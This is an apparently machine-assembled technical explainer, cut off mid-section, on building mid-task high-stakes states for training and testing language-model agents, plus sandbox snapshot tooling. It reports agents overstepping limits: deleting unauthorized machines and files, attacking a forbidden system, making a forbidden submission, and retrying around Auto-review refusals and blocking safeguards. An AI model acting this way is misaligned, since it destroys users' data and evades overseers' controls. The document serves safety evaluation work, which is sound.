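# Constructing Realistic Mid-Episode High-Stakes States for Training Language-Model Agents

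## Why an agent would be started in the middle of a task

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, a web browser, an email account or a payment system. Developers train and test agents by giving them tasks and scoring what they do. Each attempt usually runs from the first instruction to the end, but a developer can also start the agent in the middle of a task. The developer prepares a situation that an agent would normally reach only after dozens of steps, presents the record of those steps to the agent as its own past, and lets it continue from there. Much of the recent engineering behind this method aims to save computing time on long tasks. The method also lets developers train agents on rare, high-stakes moments, such as when the next command would delete the only copy of something.

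### How an agent works, and how it learns

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's instruction, a list of the available tools and some facts about the machine. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command and report the output. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message, which can take hundreds of calls.

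Codex sends the full record with every request, so at step 40 the agent has only the text describing step 25, or a summary if the harness has shortened a long record to fit the model's limit. Anyone who can put text into that record can therefore write the agent's history. But tool calls also have effects outside the prompt, such as changed files, downloaded packages and sent mail.

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and results. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during such training, divides the process into three steps. The model generates a batch of rollouts, which are episodes or parts of episodes. A scoring procedure then gives each rollout a number, called the reward, and the trainer adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices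 in better-scoring rollouts more likely. On coding tasks the scorer is often a test suite, and *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reward is usually binary, based on whether the final solution passes.

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that takes the history so far and gives probabilities for the next action. Only the model's own output counts in the update. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks out everything the environment returned, so the model learns to choose commands rather than predict what the server prints.

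Training can reward or penalise only the choices an agent makes during rollouts. Any effect on other choices depends on how well the agent generalises.

### The folder at step 40

Suppose a company's file server is nearly full, and an administrator asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent lists the largest directories, clears caches and compresses old logs. One big folder remains that nobody has touched for years. It holds the only copy of the company's customer records, but it looks like an old backup. At step 25 the agent emails the folder's owner to ask whether it can be deleted, then continues with smaller cleanups. By step 40 the owner hasn't replied, the agent still hasn't freed enough space, and it is about to delete the folder.

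Step 40 is a high-stakes state because at least one available next action would cause serious harm that is hard to undo. A careful agent might look inside the folder, ask someone else, or stop and explain why it missed the target. The scoring also needs careful design, since a scorer that measured only free disk space would give the deletion full marks. But the scoring matters only if the agent reaches step 40.

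Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that 1 episode in 2,000 reaches a moment like this, and that the agent makes the wrong choice there 5% of the time. Then

1/2,000 × 0.05 = 1/40,000

and the mistake appears once in 40,000 episodes. At forty steps an episode, that is 1.6 million steps per mistake. A trainer who wanted a 95% chance of seeing even one would need about 120,000 episodes. Start the agent at step 40 instead, and the same mistake turns up once in 20 attempts, with 59 attempts enough for the same 95% chance.

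Even when the rare mistake appears, an ordinary episode is a poor way to train the agent to avoid it. *PACT* (2026), a training method for tool-using agents, is typical in giving each rollout a single score. In a rollout of forty decisions, that score applies to all of them, even if thirty-nine were fine.

Safety researchers faced the same problem before language-model agents existed. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that it takes at least 1/ε test episodes to be confident that an agent's failure rate is below ε. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, and after 300,000 training episodes it fell so rarely that random testing needed a median of 110,000 episodes to find one fall. When they picked starting positions that a second network predicted to be dangerous, the median dropped to 33. They trained that network on data from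 earlier versions of the agent, which failed often enough to learn from.

It is much less clear how often real agents reach a moment like step 40. The nearest figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used the company's own model, Claude, to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. About 0.8% appeared irreversible. If those calls were spread evenly, about one in three forty-call episodes would contain one. But Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, and an irreversible action can be harmless. The folder example combines irreversibility with serious damage and an innocent appearance, and the 0.8% figure is not an estimate of how often all three occur together.

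Starting at step 40 doesn't give the rate at which deployed agents destroy customer records either. That rate depends on both the 5% and the 1 in 2,000, and starting at step 40 reveals only the 5%.

### What the starting point has to contain

A constructed state is a prepared starting point for an episode, made up of an agent context and an environment state. The agent context is the text and images the model sees when it chooses its next action. The environment state is everything outside the model that its actions read or change, such as files, running processes, databases and accounts.

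The logged context and the sandbox's state must match. Liu and colleagues require them to "describe the same point of an attempt", and other systems also keep them together. *Belayer* treats a prefix (the part of a trajectory before the model takes over) as ready for recovery only once it has captured the sandbox's files and running processes and linked them to the logged context. *AgentRewind* (2026), which lets an agent undo its own steps as it works, restores both the context and the sandbox to the same checkpoint.

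Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, train agents that operate software through its graphical interface. They write the saved state at step t as a tuple:

c_t = (x, h_t, o_t, e_t)

- x is the task. In the example, that is the administrator's request to free disk space.
- h_t is the history visible to the model: the earlier tool calls and their results, including the email at step 25.
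- o_t is the current observation, the latest thing to come back from the environment. For a graphical agent it would be the present screen. For the disk-space agent it might be a reading of free space that still falls short.
- e_t is a reference to the environment. It is a handle, such as the name of a saved copy, from which software can bring the server back as it was at that moment.

The first three make up the agent context. Only e_t points outside it.

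Liu and colleagues allow a new start only between turns. A model can issue several tool calls in one turn, so partway through a turn it has already committed to the remaining calls. If the disk-space agent issued calls to check its inbox and then delete the folder in the same turn, an episode meant to train the decision to delete would have to begin before both calls.

### When the two halves disagree

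Suppose the trainer gives the agent a correct history up to step 40, but the agent's tools act on a copy of the server from step 0. The logs it compressed are back at full size, the disk is fuller than its last reading, and the sent-mail folder contains no message to the owner. A single check is enough to contradict the history. The agent might then redo the work, infer that somebody is undoing it, or suspect a test, and in each case the episode is no longer about the unanswered email.

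*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that going back in a text-only task required only cutting the prompt short at an earlier point, whereas the effects of a command like rm, which deletes files, stay on the disk whatever happens to the prompt. Rolling back the files alone can also leave the environment inconsistent, because programs that are still running hold in memory the contents of files that no longer exist.

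The opposite mistake is to restore the server at step 40 but give the agent only the original instruction. The folder exists and the email has been sent, but the agent has no record of asking the owner anything. It may email the owner again, or delete the folder without seeing any reason to hesitate.

In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) deliberately started agents in the middle of coding tasks. They saved whole sandboxes (isolated machines for an agent to work in) partway through an attempt, and after a failure restored one and put a new agent with an empty history into it. This succeeded in 6 of 25 runs, five on each of five tasks, while retrying from the beginning with the same token budget succeeded in 17. The lost history was only one of four causes they identify for the gap, and splitting the budget between the first attempt and its successors also hurt. But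 the new agents had to relearn how the repository worked and work out what the previous agent had been attempting. One of them used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful attempt from the beginning needed about 90,000 over 11.

The experiment covered one inexpensive model. Graviet works for Daytona, whose sandboxes the study used, which if anything makes the unflattering main result more credible. Besides the progress that existed only in the lost history, some existed only on the machine. On a further task, where the progress was in a database, the agent solved 4 of 5 attempts when the full machine was restored, but none when only the source code changes were restored.

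### Three routes to the same moment

A trainer can start an agent in the middle of a task by restoring a saved state. When an agent reaches step 40 of a real run, for example, software saves a snapshot of the server along with the agent's context, and loads both again later. A trainer can also replay the log of such a run, either by executing its actions again on a fresh server or by just showing its text to a model and sampling the next step. Another option is to have a person or a model write earlier steps that never happened, and then supply an environment that matches them.

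| Route | What it needs | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Restore | A run that reached the moment, and a snapshot taken there with the matching context | The real history, and as much of the machine as the snapshot covers |
| Replay by running the actions again | A log of the actions, and a fresh copy of the starting environment | The actions; the resulting state only if the environment responds as it did before |
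| Replay by showing the text | A log | The agent context, with no working environment behind it |
| Write | An author for the history, and an environment or simulated tool results that agree with it | Nothing from a real run; consistency depends on the author |

The routes differ in speed and reliability. Chai and colleagues measured about 3 seconds to restore a saved state, against 11 to 16 seconds to replay ten steps, and they warn that replay can drift when an interface loads at a slightly different speed. Showing the model only the text requires no machine to restore or replay. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety test, cuts recorded trajectories just after the risky information appears and gives the resulting prefix to the model under test. Invented tool results can also replace much of an environment, and in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a small language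 model simulates all of it. Writing is the only one of the three routes that doesn't require an agent to have already reached the dangerous moment, which matters a lot if that happens once in 2,000 episodes.

### Going back in a game, and on a server

The best-known precedent is *Go-Explore*, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) developed for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that demands hundreds of precise moves between rewards. They argued that learning algorithms found promising places in the game but failed to get back to them. Go-Explore kept an archive of the places it had visited, chose one, returned to it without experimenting on the way, and only then tried new moves. It could return by repeating the stored moves, but loading a saved emulator state cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten. The method scored over 43,000 points, almost four times the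 previous best. To turn the moves it found into a policy that could cope with randomness, they used an algorithm by Salimans and Chen, which starts the player near the end of a successful run and shifts the start earlier as the player improves. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) applied the same approach to a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf, a task on which a standard algorithm had found no reward in a billion frames.

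Games are unusually easy to restore to an earlier point. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a newer method that branches from earlier moments of Atari games, saves everything that affects the game, including the emulator's state and its random-number generator, so the random sequence also resumes where it left off.

People log in to the company's server and change files while the agent works, and resetting the machine does not erase their memory of what happened. Restoring a snapshot also does not remove the email sent at step 25 from the owner's inbox, and replaying the earlier steps against a real mail account sends it again. If the owner has replied by the time the trainer loads the saved state, the mail provider's records no longer match the agent's history.

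*Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) states the requirement as a formal assumption: a restored state must respond to each possible action with the same probabilities as the original did. This is hard to check on a live server. Chai and colleagues compare what the agent sees and how the task scores before and after a restore, but they note that passing these checks does not guarantee the same future when external services or asynchronous events are involved. Ecoffet and colleagues had already written in 2019 that returning to a state is easiest when the world is deterministic and resettable, and they gave learning directly in the real world as an example of a setting that is neither.

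## What makes a moment high-stakes, and where such moments are found

A trainer who can start an episode at any moment still has to choose which moments to use. A usable high-stakes state needs a harmful action within reach, a safe action that still serves the task, evidence from which a careful agent could recognise the danger, an ordinary reason to press on, and a way to score the outcome. The folder at step 40 meets all five requirements, and would be unusable if it failed any of them.

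### Testing the folder

The agent's account can delete the folder, which holds the only copy of the records. If the account could only read the folder, the deletion would fail and nothing would be at stake. If a nightly backup held the same records, somebody could undo the deletion in an hour, and punishing the deletion heavily in training would teach the agent to avoid routine cleanup.

The agent also has safe options, such as moving the folder to another disk or asking the administrator. If there were no other disk, nobody answered, and the scorer failed every run that missed the target, the agent could only destroy the records or fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests set in email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, where every task can be completed safely. But asking for permission isn't always right. In one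 test environment in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), asking for confirmation is a fault when the task is already clear.

Missing evidence is the easiest flaw to overlook, because the trainer already knows what the folder holds. The agent knows only what is in its context and what its tools can find. The evidence that deleting the folder is dangerous might be a customer database in its listing and a backup catalogue with no entry for that database. If the catalogue instead wrongly lists a good copy at another site, a careful agent will open the folder, check the catalogue, find the entry and delete the folder, while a careless agent will delete it without looking. Both lose the records and get the same penalty, so the careful agent is punished for bad luck and gains nothing by checking.

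Some arithmetic shows what the agent would learn from this. Let p be the probability that the folder is irreplaceable, given everything the agent could discover. If a correct deletion is worth 1 and a disastrous one costs 1,000, the average value of deleting is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000

which is positive only when p is below about 1 in 1,000. An agent that finds a catalogued backup may well be below that line, and deleting is then a reasonable choice that occasionally goes wrong. But if the trainer includes only the folders where it went wrong, p is 1 throughout training, and the agent learns never to delete a folder, however good its backup. (Adding harmless twins of the same state is one remedy.) The evidence doesn't have to prove that the records are precious, either. With stakes this lopsided, failing to find a second copy is reason enough to stop.

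The wording of the instructions can change the result a great deal. In tests that OpenAI reports in the Astra card, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where the internet appeared to be reachable. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. With the limit stated, the exercise mostly tests obedience rather than judgement about what is allowed. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much that affected its actions.

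The agent also has an ordinary reason to continue, because the disk is still too full. If the smaller cleanups had freed enough space by step 39, hardly any agent would touch the folder, and nearly every run would get the same score. The reason can be as routine as a simple request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) notes that requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can mask commands that destroy data.

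Finally, the scorer needs at least two checks. The first is whether the records still exist anywhere, since an agent that moved them to another disk has done no harm. The second is whether the agent freed the space or honestly explained why it couldn't. With only the first check, an agent that did nothing would get full marks.

The GPT-5.6 card reports two scores for OpenAI's own destructive-actions test. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of that release's three models, scored 0.83 for leaving the user's data alone, but only 0.44 for doing so and completing the task correctly. If both scores are shares of runs, Sol protected the data but failed the task in 39% of them.

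### From an incident to a specification

Real failures are a good source of high-stakes states, partly because the designer doesn't have to invent a reason for the agent to press on. One incident in the GPT-5.6 card resembles the folder case. A user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. Sol couldn't find their names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost.

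To specify this episode, a trainer can work backwards from the harm. The episode should begin just after the search for the three names has failed. If it started much earlier, many runs would find the right machines and never face the decision. If it started after the substitution, the mistake would already be in the agent's history, and the episode would test whether the agent admits it. The evidence against substituting other machines is that their names don't match and they have active processes. The agent has a reason to continue because the user asked it to delete three machines and three are available. It can safely search elsewhere or ask. The scorer checks that the wrong machines are intact and, if the trainer has placed the right ones somewhere the agent can find them, that those have been deleted.

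The trainer would then vary the names, the number of machines and the kind of resource, because a model trained on one exact copy might learn to be careful only with virtual machines.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company using incidents in this way. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI saw failures its existing evaluations had missed. In one case, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark it was working on called for a public submission. The model made one despite restrictions meant to prevent it, whereas earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, the model kept trying to obtain other systems' private solutions after a safeguard had blocked it.

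OpenAI paused access, built adversarial evaluations from the failures it had observed, and later restored limited access. It argues that a useful evaluation should match real deployment in the kinds and lengths of its trajectories. Length matters because the model was worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts, and a short test with the instruction three messages back would miss that problem. OpenAI also warns that every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A specification for that kind of failure needs to include the earlier steps as well as the last one, and choosing the starting point is much harder than it was for the virtual machines.

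OpenAI says that better performance on the incident-derived evaluations led to safer behaviour in production, but it gives no figures. It had also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, added a monitor that reviews whole trajectories and can pause a session, and given users more control. It replayed some of the incident environments to test the new safeguards. The claim is plausible, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the evaluations.

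A later example separates training and testing further. Difficult problems from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym played a central part in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Afterwards, OpenAI took some of the hardest of those problems and planted a second copy of the prize in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

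This test meets the criteria well. Repeated failure on a nearly impossible problem gives the agent a strong reason to press on, and it can always keep trying honestly or give up. OpenAI says it built no training environments to target the test, although its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. Astra's result of zero is therefore some evidence that this training carried over to the test, but OpenAI cautions that two planted services in an unusual setting provide little evidence about other work.

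### Introducing the danger while the agent works

A trainer can also start an episode at the beginning and introduce the danger while the agent works. OpenAI did this after noticing that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they encountered edits a user had made while they were working. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a "user model" that made conflicting edits during rollouts. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the agent received positive reinforcement if it did not revert the user's changes.

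The setup has most of what a high-stakes state needs. The harmful action is wiping out the user's work, the evidence is a file that no longer matches what the agent wrote, and the reason to press on is that the user's edit gets in the way. The agent can instead work around the edit or ask about it. Comparing the files at the end shows whether the edit survived.

A similar event would fit the disk-space task. At step 20, the agent looks inside the folder and finds only an old backup. At step 35, a simulated colleague moves the customer records into the folder. A careful agent looks again before deleting it and notices the change.

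The advantage of this method is realism. The agent took every step in its history, and those steps produced the server's current state, so the history and the server always match. The colleague still has to behave plausibly, and one who always interferes with whichever file the agent last touched would soon look odd.

The method takes more compute because every attempt repeats the earlier steps. At forty steps each, the 59 attempts from the first section's example come to 2,360 steps, of which 2,301 fall before the decision. Some of those earlier steps can also help train the agent to clean up a disk, but a prepared start would skip them.

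Timing is also harder to control with live events. A program can wait until the agent has opened a file and then edit it, but the agent may finish the task before the edit or never open the file. In the disk-space task, it might find enough space elsewhere and ignore the folder. A prepared start puts every attempt at the same decision with the same history, which makes choices easier to compare. Live events suit dangers that come from outside, but they are less useful when the danger depends on the agent's own earlier choices, such as sending one email at step 25 and then treating silence as consent.

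OpenAI has used prepared starts for testing. In one evaluation in the Astra card, each rollout begins immediately after Auto-review, a second model that checks certain risky commands, has refused a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of rollouts at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by repeating something similar, and Astra never did. In another evaluation, rollouts begin after the environment has returned a warning or an access error, and the rates were 64% for Sol and 19% for Astra. OpenAI describes most of those situations as low-stakes. With an ordinary start, testers would have had to wait for each agent to run into a refusal.

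### What the Codex scores show

OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and GPT-5.6 card. Higher scores are better.

| Model | December 2025 card | April 2026 card | July 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
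| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.83 |

We can't tell from the scores how much of the jump from 0.76 to 0.88 came from training with the simulated user and how much came from prompting. OpenAI had already described the same training, in nearly the same words, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and then for GPT-5.2-Codex. The GPT-5.3-Codex card adds that the command-line version of Codex includes extra prompting so that the model clarifies conflicting edits with the user before going on. OpenAI later confirmed that its earlier evaluations had used additional prompting of this kind. The models differed in other ways as well.

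OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting data without relying on extra cautious prompting, which may explain part of Sol's lower score. The two smaller models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73.

A second test in the GPT-5.5 card suggests that an agent can learn to leave other people's edits alone without learning to keep track of which changes are its own. In this test, the agent has to undo its own work after a long rollout while preserving the user's work, so it has to delete some things. GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88 on the first test, scored 0.08 for preserving the user's work and 0.01 for a perfect reversion. GPT-5.2-Codex had a lower avoidance score on the first test but did better on this one, with 0.18 and 0.09. OpenAI then trained its agents directly on this situation, using simulated user work, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.57 and 0.52.

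### How often agents destroy things

The blogger thezvi pointed out in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that a model that avoids destructive actions 88% of the time still fails to avoid them 12% of the time. That is a fair warning about the model, but the test deliberately creates a conflict, so 12% isn't the rate at which the model destroys users' work in ordinary use.

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of destructive behaviour varies widely with the setting. It scored 0.83 on the conflicting-edits test, a failure rate of 17%. In the adversarial workplace tasks in the Astra card, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases, and in none once it had instructions about when to seek the user's approval. (Astra scored 0.0% with or without them.) *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) attributes a much smaller figure to OpenAI's June preview card: destructive behaviour in 0.019% of simulated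 internal use, against 0.003% for GPT-5.5. If those figures are right, Sol's failure rate on the conflicting-edits test was about 900 times its rate of destructive behaviour in simulated internal use, which was still about six times GPT-5.5's.

OpenAI also compared Sol and Astra on 54,218 tasks taken from its own staff's use of Codex. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's responses (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%) as something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. That category includes deleting cloud data without approval, disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive files, so these rates also cover more than destructive actions. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognizing that it was in a test, known as evaluation awareness, in 9.6% of trajectories, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded those cases, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

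The evidence of actual damage is only anecdotal. In July 2026, a week after the GPT-5.6 card came out, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on "a handful of reports" that the model had unexpectedly deleted files. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* mentions two developers who had complained publicly of irreversible losses, and Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* mentions the deletion of whole production databases. OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but did not publish the number of affected sessions, which would be needed to calculate a rate.

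Sottiaux said the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model tried to point the home directory setting to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This was an accident rather than a decision to take a risk with an old folder. A trainer could still build a state around it by starting the agent just before the deletion, with the setting still pointing at the real files, and scoring whether it checks the path, which would take one command. But ordinary software can make the same check every time, and Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), citing The Decoder, reports that OpenAI has since changed Codex to verify the target of any deletion command before running it.

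## Saving and restoring containers and virtual machines

Once a trainer has chosen step 40, the most direct way to return to it is to restore a saved copy of the server. A copy of the disk may not be enough, because running programs also keep information in memory that is lost when they stop, such as which files they have open and how far they have got through a job. How much of this information a trainer has to save depends on the task.

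### Containers and microVMs

A process is a running program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process memory and processor time, and reads and writes files for it. A container is a group of processes that share the host machine's kernel but have their own view of the files and running processes. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's harness usually starts a container from an image that holds the required software, runs the tool calls inside it, and removes it when the task ends.

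A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A microVM is a virtual machine with very little simulated hardware, which lets it start quickly. Firecracker is a program from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running microVMs. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reports that Firecracker boots a minimal Linux system in about 200 milliseconds and can restore a saved one in as little as 4 milliseconds.

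The host can copy a virtual machine's memory as one block, regardless of what is running inside. According to crosvm's *Architecture* page, this virtual-machine program freezes the virtual processors and then the simulated devices before writing their state and the memory to disk. For containers, the usual tool is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), which stops the chosen processes, saves their memory, threads and open files, and can later rebuild the processes from that record.

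A saved copy of a container or virtual machine doesn't necessarily include its disk. Dong and colleagues point out that Firecracker snapshots and CRIU both capture memory but need a separate mechanism for files on disk.

### Layers of files

Copying a whole server for every attempt would be slow, and most of each copy would be identical to the last. Copy-on-write avoids this by letting copies share data until one of them changes it. The Linux filesystem overlayfs does this with layers. It presents programs with a single set of files, made from one writable layer on top of several read-only ones. When a program edits a file from a lower layer, the kernel copies the file to the top layer and changes the copy. When a program deletes such a file, the kernel hides the original with a marker in the top layer.

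An agent can delete the folder of customer records in one attempt after another, because the trainer restores it each time by discarding the top layer.

For this task, though, the markers cause a problem. Deleting a file from a lower layer frees no space because the original stays there, and compressing a log from a lower layer uses more space. The agent would clear cache after cache with no increase in its free-space reading. A trainer can avoid this by placing the layers underneath the server's filesystem, at the level of disk blocks. The disk then looks ordinary to the server, and deleting a folder frees space as usual.

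Copy-on-write also works for memory. When a Linux process calls fork, the kernel creates a second process that shares the first one's memory, and copies a small page of that memory only when one of the two processes writes to it.

### Saving the server at step 40

| Part of the situation | Where it is |
|---|---|
| The old folder, the compressed logs, the backup catalogue, the server's copy of the sent email | Files |
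| A database program's open files and unwritten changes; the current directory and settings of an open shell | Process memory |
| The administrator's request, the record of emailing the owner, the latest free-space reading | Agent context |
| The message in the owner's inbox | Outside the sandbox, where no snapshot reaches |

The harness has to save checkpoints regularly because nobody knows during the run which step will be of interest, and the trainer can choose among them afterwards. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, can save a checkpoint every three turns, for example, although its checkpoints are meant for recovering evaluations that crash. Many turns need no new checkpoint. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Crab* that more than 75% of agent turns left nothing that a recovery would need, since agents spend much of their time reading.

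A full save at step 40 would go like this:

1. The harness waits for the last tool call to finish and holds back the next request to the model.
2. The sandbox software pauses every process on the server.
3. It copies the memory and freezes the current file layer while everything is still paused.
4. The harness saves the conversation up to the same point and gives it the same label as the machine's copy.
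5. Once all the parts are safely stored, the software lists the checkpoint as usable and lets the server continue.

To restore a saved state, the software prepares a fresh sandbox, puts back the files, and rebuilds the processes but keeps them paused. The harness loads the conversation. Then the processes start running and the model chooses its next action.

The conversation is the easiest part of an agent's state to save, and some agent frameworks save little else. In tests on code repair and heavy command-line work, Wu and colleagues found that restoring only the conversation led to a correct recovery 8% of the time. Their system, which also restores whatever each turn changed on the machine, recovered correctly 100% of the time.

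Systems built for recovery sometimes change the conversation on purpose. After a rollback, Guo and colleagues' system adds a description of the restored state and the outcomes of earlier attempts, so that the agent doesn't repeat a mistake. A trainer would have to switch that off, because an agent that has read how the last deletion turned out is no longer facing the original decision at step 40.

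### Why files and memory must come from the same moment

Suppose the agent has started a script that compresses old logs in the background. The script writes a compressed copy of each log and adds the log's name to a list in memory. After compressing the last log, it deletes every original on the list.

Now suppose the saved files are one second older than the saved memory. In memory, log 17 is already on the list, but its compressed copy on disk is only half written. After the restore, the script runs to the end and deletes the original. The restore has caused the loss of half the log, but the scorer may well attribute that loss to the agent.

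The script also fails if the files are newer than the memory, but in a different way. Here the disk was saved just after the script deleted the originals, while the memory was saved when the script was about to compress log 17. When the script resumes, it looks for log 17, finds that it no longer exists, and stops with an error. The agent reads that error at step 41, and nothing in its history explains it.

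Guo and colleagues warn that separate captures can describe "an environment that never existed". This mismatch is easy to create by accident because different software often handles each part. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security study of agent checkpoints, found that some designs restore components of the state independently.

### How DeltaBox keeps them together

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox to move between saved states within milliseconds. It saves only the changes between consecutive states, because those states are nearly identical. In their coding tasks, one step changed on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files.

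DeltaBox uses a modified overlayfs for files. The standard version fixes its stack of layers at the start, and changing the stack requires detaching the whole filesystem, which is impossible while a program has files open there. Restarting the agent's worker process (the program that carries out its actions inside the sandbox) to release those files took 0.4 to 17 seconds in Dong and colleagues' workloads. DeltaBox changes the stack in place in 0.19 milliseconds. To save a state, it makes the writable layer read-only and puts an empty writable layer above it. To restore a saved state, it selects that state's layers and adds a new writable layer. The switch takes the same time whether the saved state is one step back or fifteen.

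To handle files that were already open, DeltaBox numbers each switch. When a program next uses one of these files, the kernel checks whether the file's number is out of date and, if so, finds the right version. If the file existed only in a layer that DeltaBox has discarded, the program can keep using a private copy, but the file doesn't reappear under its old name.

DeltaBox saves memory by forking the worker process between actions and freezing the new process as a template. To restore the saved state, it forks the template. The resulting process continues from the instruction right after the checkpoint and shares the template's memory until it writes something. CRIU also writes a copy to disk in the background in case the template is no longer available.

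A coordinator called the StateManager matches each template with the right files. It keeps a tree of saved states, and each entry records the file layers, the CRIU copy and the template if it still exists. It saves only when the worker has finished its action, has no half-written files and is waiting for a command. It adds the entry to the tree last, so a save that crashes halfway leaves no entry and can't be restored.

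To restore a state, the StateManager stops the current worker, switches the files back and forks the template. The last two steps can overlap slightly, but the new worker waits for a command, and the StateManager sends one only after both steps have finished. The worker therefore never acts on the wrong files.

### What the timings mean for a trainer

Dong and colleagues measured DeltaBox on searches for fixes to real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. In each search, an agent tries several fixes from the same point and keeps returning to earlier points, which takes about 28 restores. The researchers used their own hardware to run E2B and CubeSandbox, two sandbox systems that save and restore whole virtual machines.

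| Method | Mean time to save | Mean time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Copying the files and repeating the actions | 313 ms, once per run | 14.2 s |

Copying files accounts for only 4% of the 14.2 seconds. The rest is spent restarting the agent, reloading its indexes and rerunning its earlier commands. DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds exclude the CRIU copy, which continues in the background while the agent waits for the model's reply.

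Dong and colleagues ran these tests of their own system on a single server, and the comparison isn't quite like for like because E2B and CubeSandbox normally give each branch a separate virtual machine, while DeltaBox runs many branches inside one. Sharing a kernel this way is faster, but a branch that crashed the kernel would crash the others too. Dong and colleagues also cite E2B's figure of about 4 seconds per gigabyte for a snapshot of a whole machine, though the setup they tested saves only what has changed. A single trial of E2B in the documentation for *Runtime Checkpoint Control* took 1.5 seconds to save and 2.3 to restore. Those times include the network request and other overhead, so they don't contradict Dong and colleagues' results, but they do little to confirm them.

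DeltaBox also created up to 64 branches from one template, at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. Restoring the state for the 59 attempts in the first section's example, one after another, would take about 0.1 seconds in total with DeltaBox, 25 seconds with E2B and 14 minutes by repeating the actions. The difference between DeltaBox and E2B would hardly matter if each attempt then ran for an hour. But an attempt that starts at step 40 may end after a couple of commands, which makes setup a larger share of the total time. Dong and colleagues calculate from their measurements with a small model that, if training had to wait for every sandbox to start, the graphics processors would be busy 95–97% of the time with DeltaBox and 66–67% with E2B.

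The fastest restore method, forking, works only if the worker has a single thread and no child processes, conditions the disk-space server might not meet. Otherwise DeltaBox uses the CRIU copy, which took 9.29 milliseconds in these tests and would probably take longer for a server with a large database in memory. Templates also occupy memory and are lost when the machine restarts, so a trainer who wants to use a collection of starting points for months has to rely on the copies on disk.

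A more serious limitation for this task is that DeltaBox saves only the files in the part of the disk it manages, which was a code repository in these tests. An agent cleaning up a whole server would change files outside the repository.

### Saving the disk and booting again

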